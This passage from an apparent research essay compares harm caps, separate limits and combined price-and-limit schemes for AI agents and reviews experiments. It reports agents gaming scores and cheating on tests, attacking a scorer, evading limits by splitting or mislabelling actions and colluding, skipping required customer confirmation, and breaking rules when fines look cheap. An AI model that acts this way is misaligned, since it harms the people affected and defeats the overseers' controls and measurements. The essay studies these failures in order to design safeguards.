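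| Rule | Skipped checks | Postponed clinics | Total shortcuts | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money cap, checks priced at $10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | $10 million |
| Money cap, correct prices | 0 | 50 | 50 | $1 million |
| Separate limits | 10 | 50 | 60 | $2 million |
| Combined, checks priced at $10,000 | 10 | 45 | 55 | $1.9 million |
| Combined, correct prices | 0 | 50 | 50 | $1 million |

Separate limits do far better than a cap with a bad price but worse than a cap with good prices, because the agent uses up both limits. The combined scheme reduces the damage from the bad price about as much as separate limits do. If the hospital later corrects the price, the agent stops skipping checks under the combined scheme but still skips 10 under separate limits.

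An agent can still substitute one harm for another within a limit. If a limit on records counts a psychiatric diagnosis the same as an email address, an agent that gains more from exposing diagnoses will expose those. *G-CARB* has a similar gap because it counts a run as harmful if any of its five kinds of event occurs. After one privacy event, a financial event in the same run adds nothing to the score.

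An agent can split an action to stay under a limit on records, as it can with money, unless the limit covers all agents over a period. It can also evade a limit by mislabelling what it does. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let colluding agents label final transfers as refundable, the shared account admitted $1.0 million and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. That test used money, but labelling patient records as anonymous would evade a limit on records in the same way. The combined scheme has this weakness too, since both its limits and its prices depend on correct labels.

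A limit that the agent merely knows about may have little effect. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated markets with a limit on the size of their positions. In one setting, the share of trades that broke the limit ranged from 2% for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. In another setting, no model broke it. The operator therefore has to enforce limits outside the agent.

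Tomashevskiy's method adds a limit on each step to a total budget. A budget that applies only to expected harm still allows short bursts of dangerous behaviour, so his system sets

limit for the next step = remaining budget ÷ remaining steps,

and tightens it further when conditions are dangerous. If the agent proposes a step above the limit, the system substitutes a safer one. In four driving simulations, this reduced the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. The guarantee depends on accurate cost estimates and on a safer step being available. The basic formula also lets unspent allowance build up. With $1 million for 1,000 steps, the limit starts at $1,000, but an agent that spent nothing on the first 999 steps could spend the full $1 million on the last. An operator would need to add a fixed maximum per step.

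Like the other schemes, the combined scheme doesn't account for harms that have neither a price nor a limit. Where a hard limit is above zero, an agent is also likely to cause as much harm as the limit allows, which is another reason to make the gravest harms impossible instead of allowing a small amount of them.

### Agents that exploit their scores

An estimate of harm is a score, and agents have exploited other kinds of scores. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended.

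The cheating made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust, and adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

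METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

An agent can also break rules and still score well without deliberately cheating. Sikaroudi tested airline service agents that had to get a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking, while simulated customers pressed them to skip this step. In one set of runs, the agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark still gave full marks for 8 of them because the final booking was correct. A safeguard that judged harm only by the final state of the database would miss the same violations.

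None of these agents was working under a cap on harm, so the evidence is indirect. It shows that some current agents will manipulate a score when that helps them succeed, so it is risky to let an agent influence its own harm estimate.

### Experiments on priced harm

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI agent under a cap on priced harm switches to the underpriced kinds. The closest is probably the study of fines in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), in which 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

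When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models always complied. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. The other five still complied every time. A well-known study of daycare centres found a similar effect. More parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price for lateness.

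A price on harm might have the same effect if the agent can see it. But the added text also told the models that they probably wouldn't be caught, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the price from that of weak enforcement. A fine also differs from a cap, because the models could break the rule any number of times and had no allowance to use up.

Fines may also be too small to deter an agent. In *Position* (2026), a study of collusion between price-setting AI agents, another model acted as a warden and fined them. The fines were generally a few per cent of profits and had little effect on collusion.

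A direct test would give an agent two harmful shortcuts in a simulated workplace and vary the price of one while keeping the true harm of both fixed. If the theory is right, the agent should switch shortcuts when the other one starts to offer more benefit for its price. Researchers could repeat the test with separate limits and with the combined scheme. They should test both agents that only read the prices in a prompt and agents trained under the cap, because the mathematics assumes an agent that finds the best plan. A prompted language model may search much less thoroughly, and may refuse some shortcuts whatever their price.
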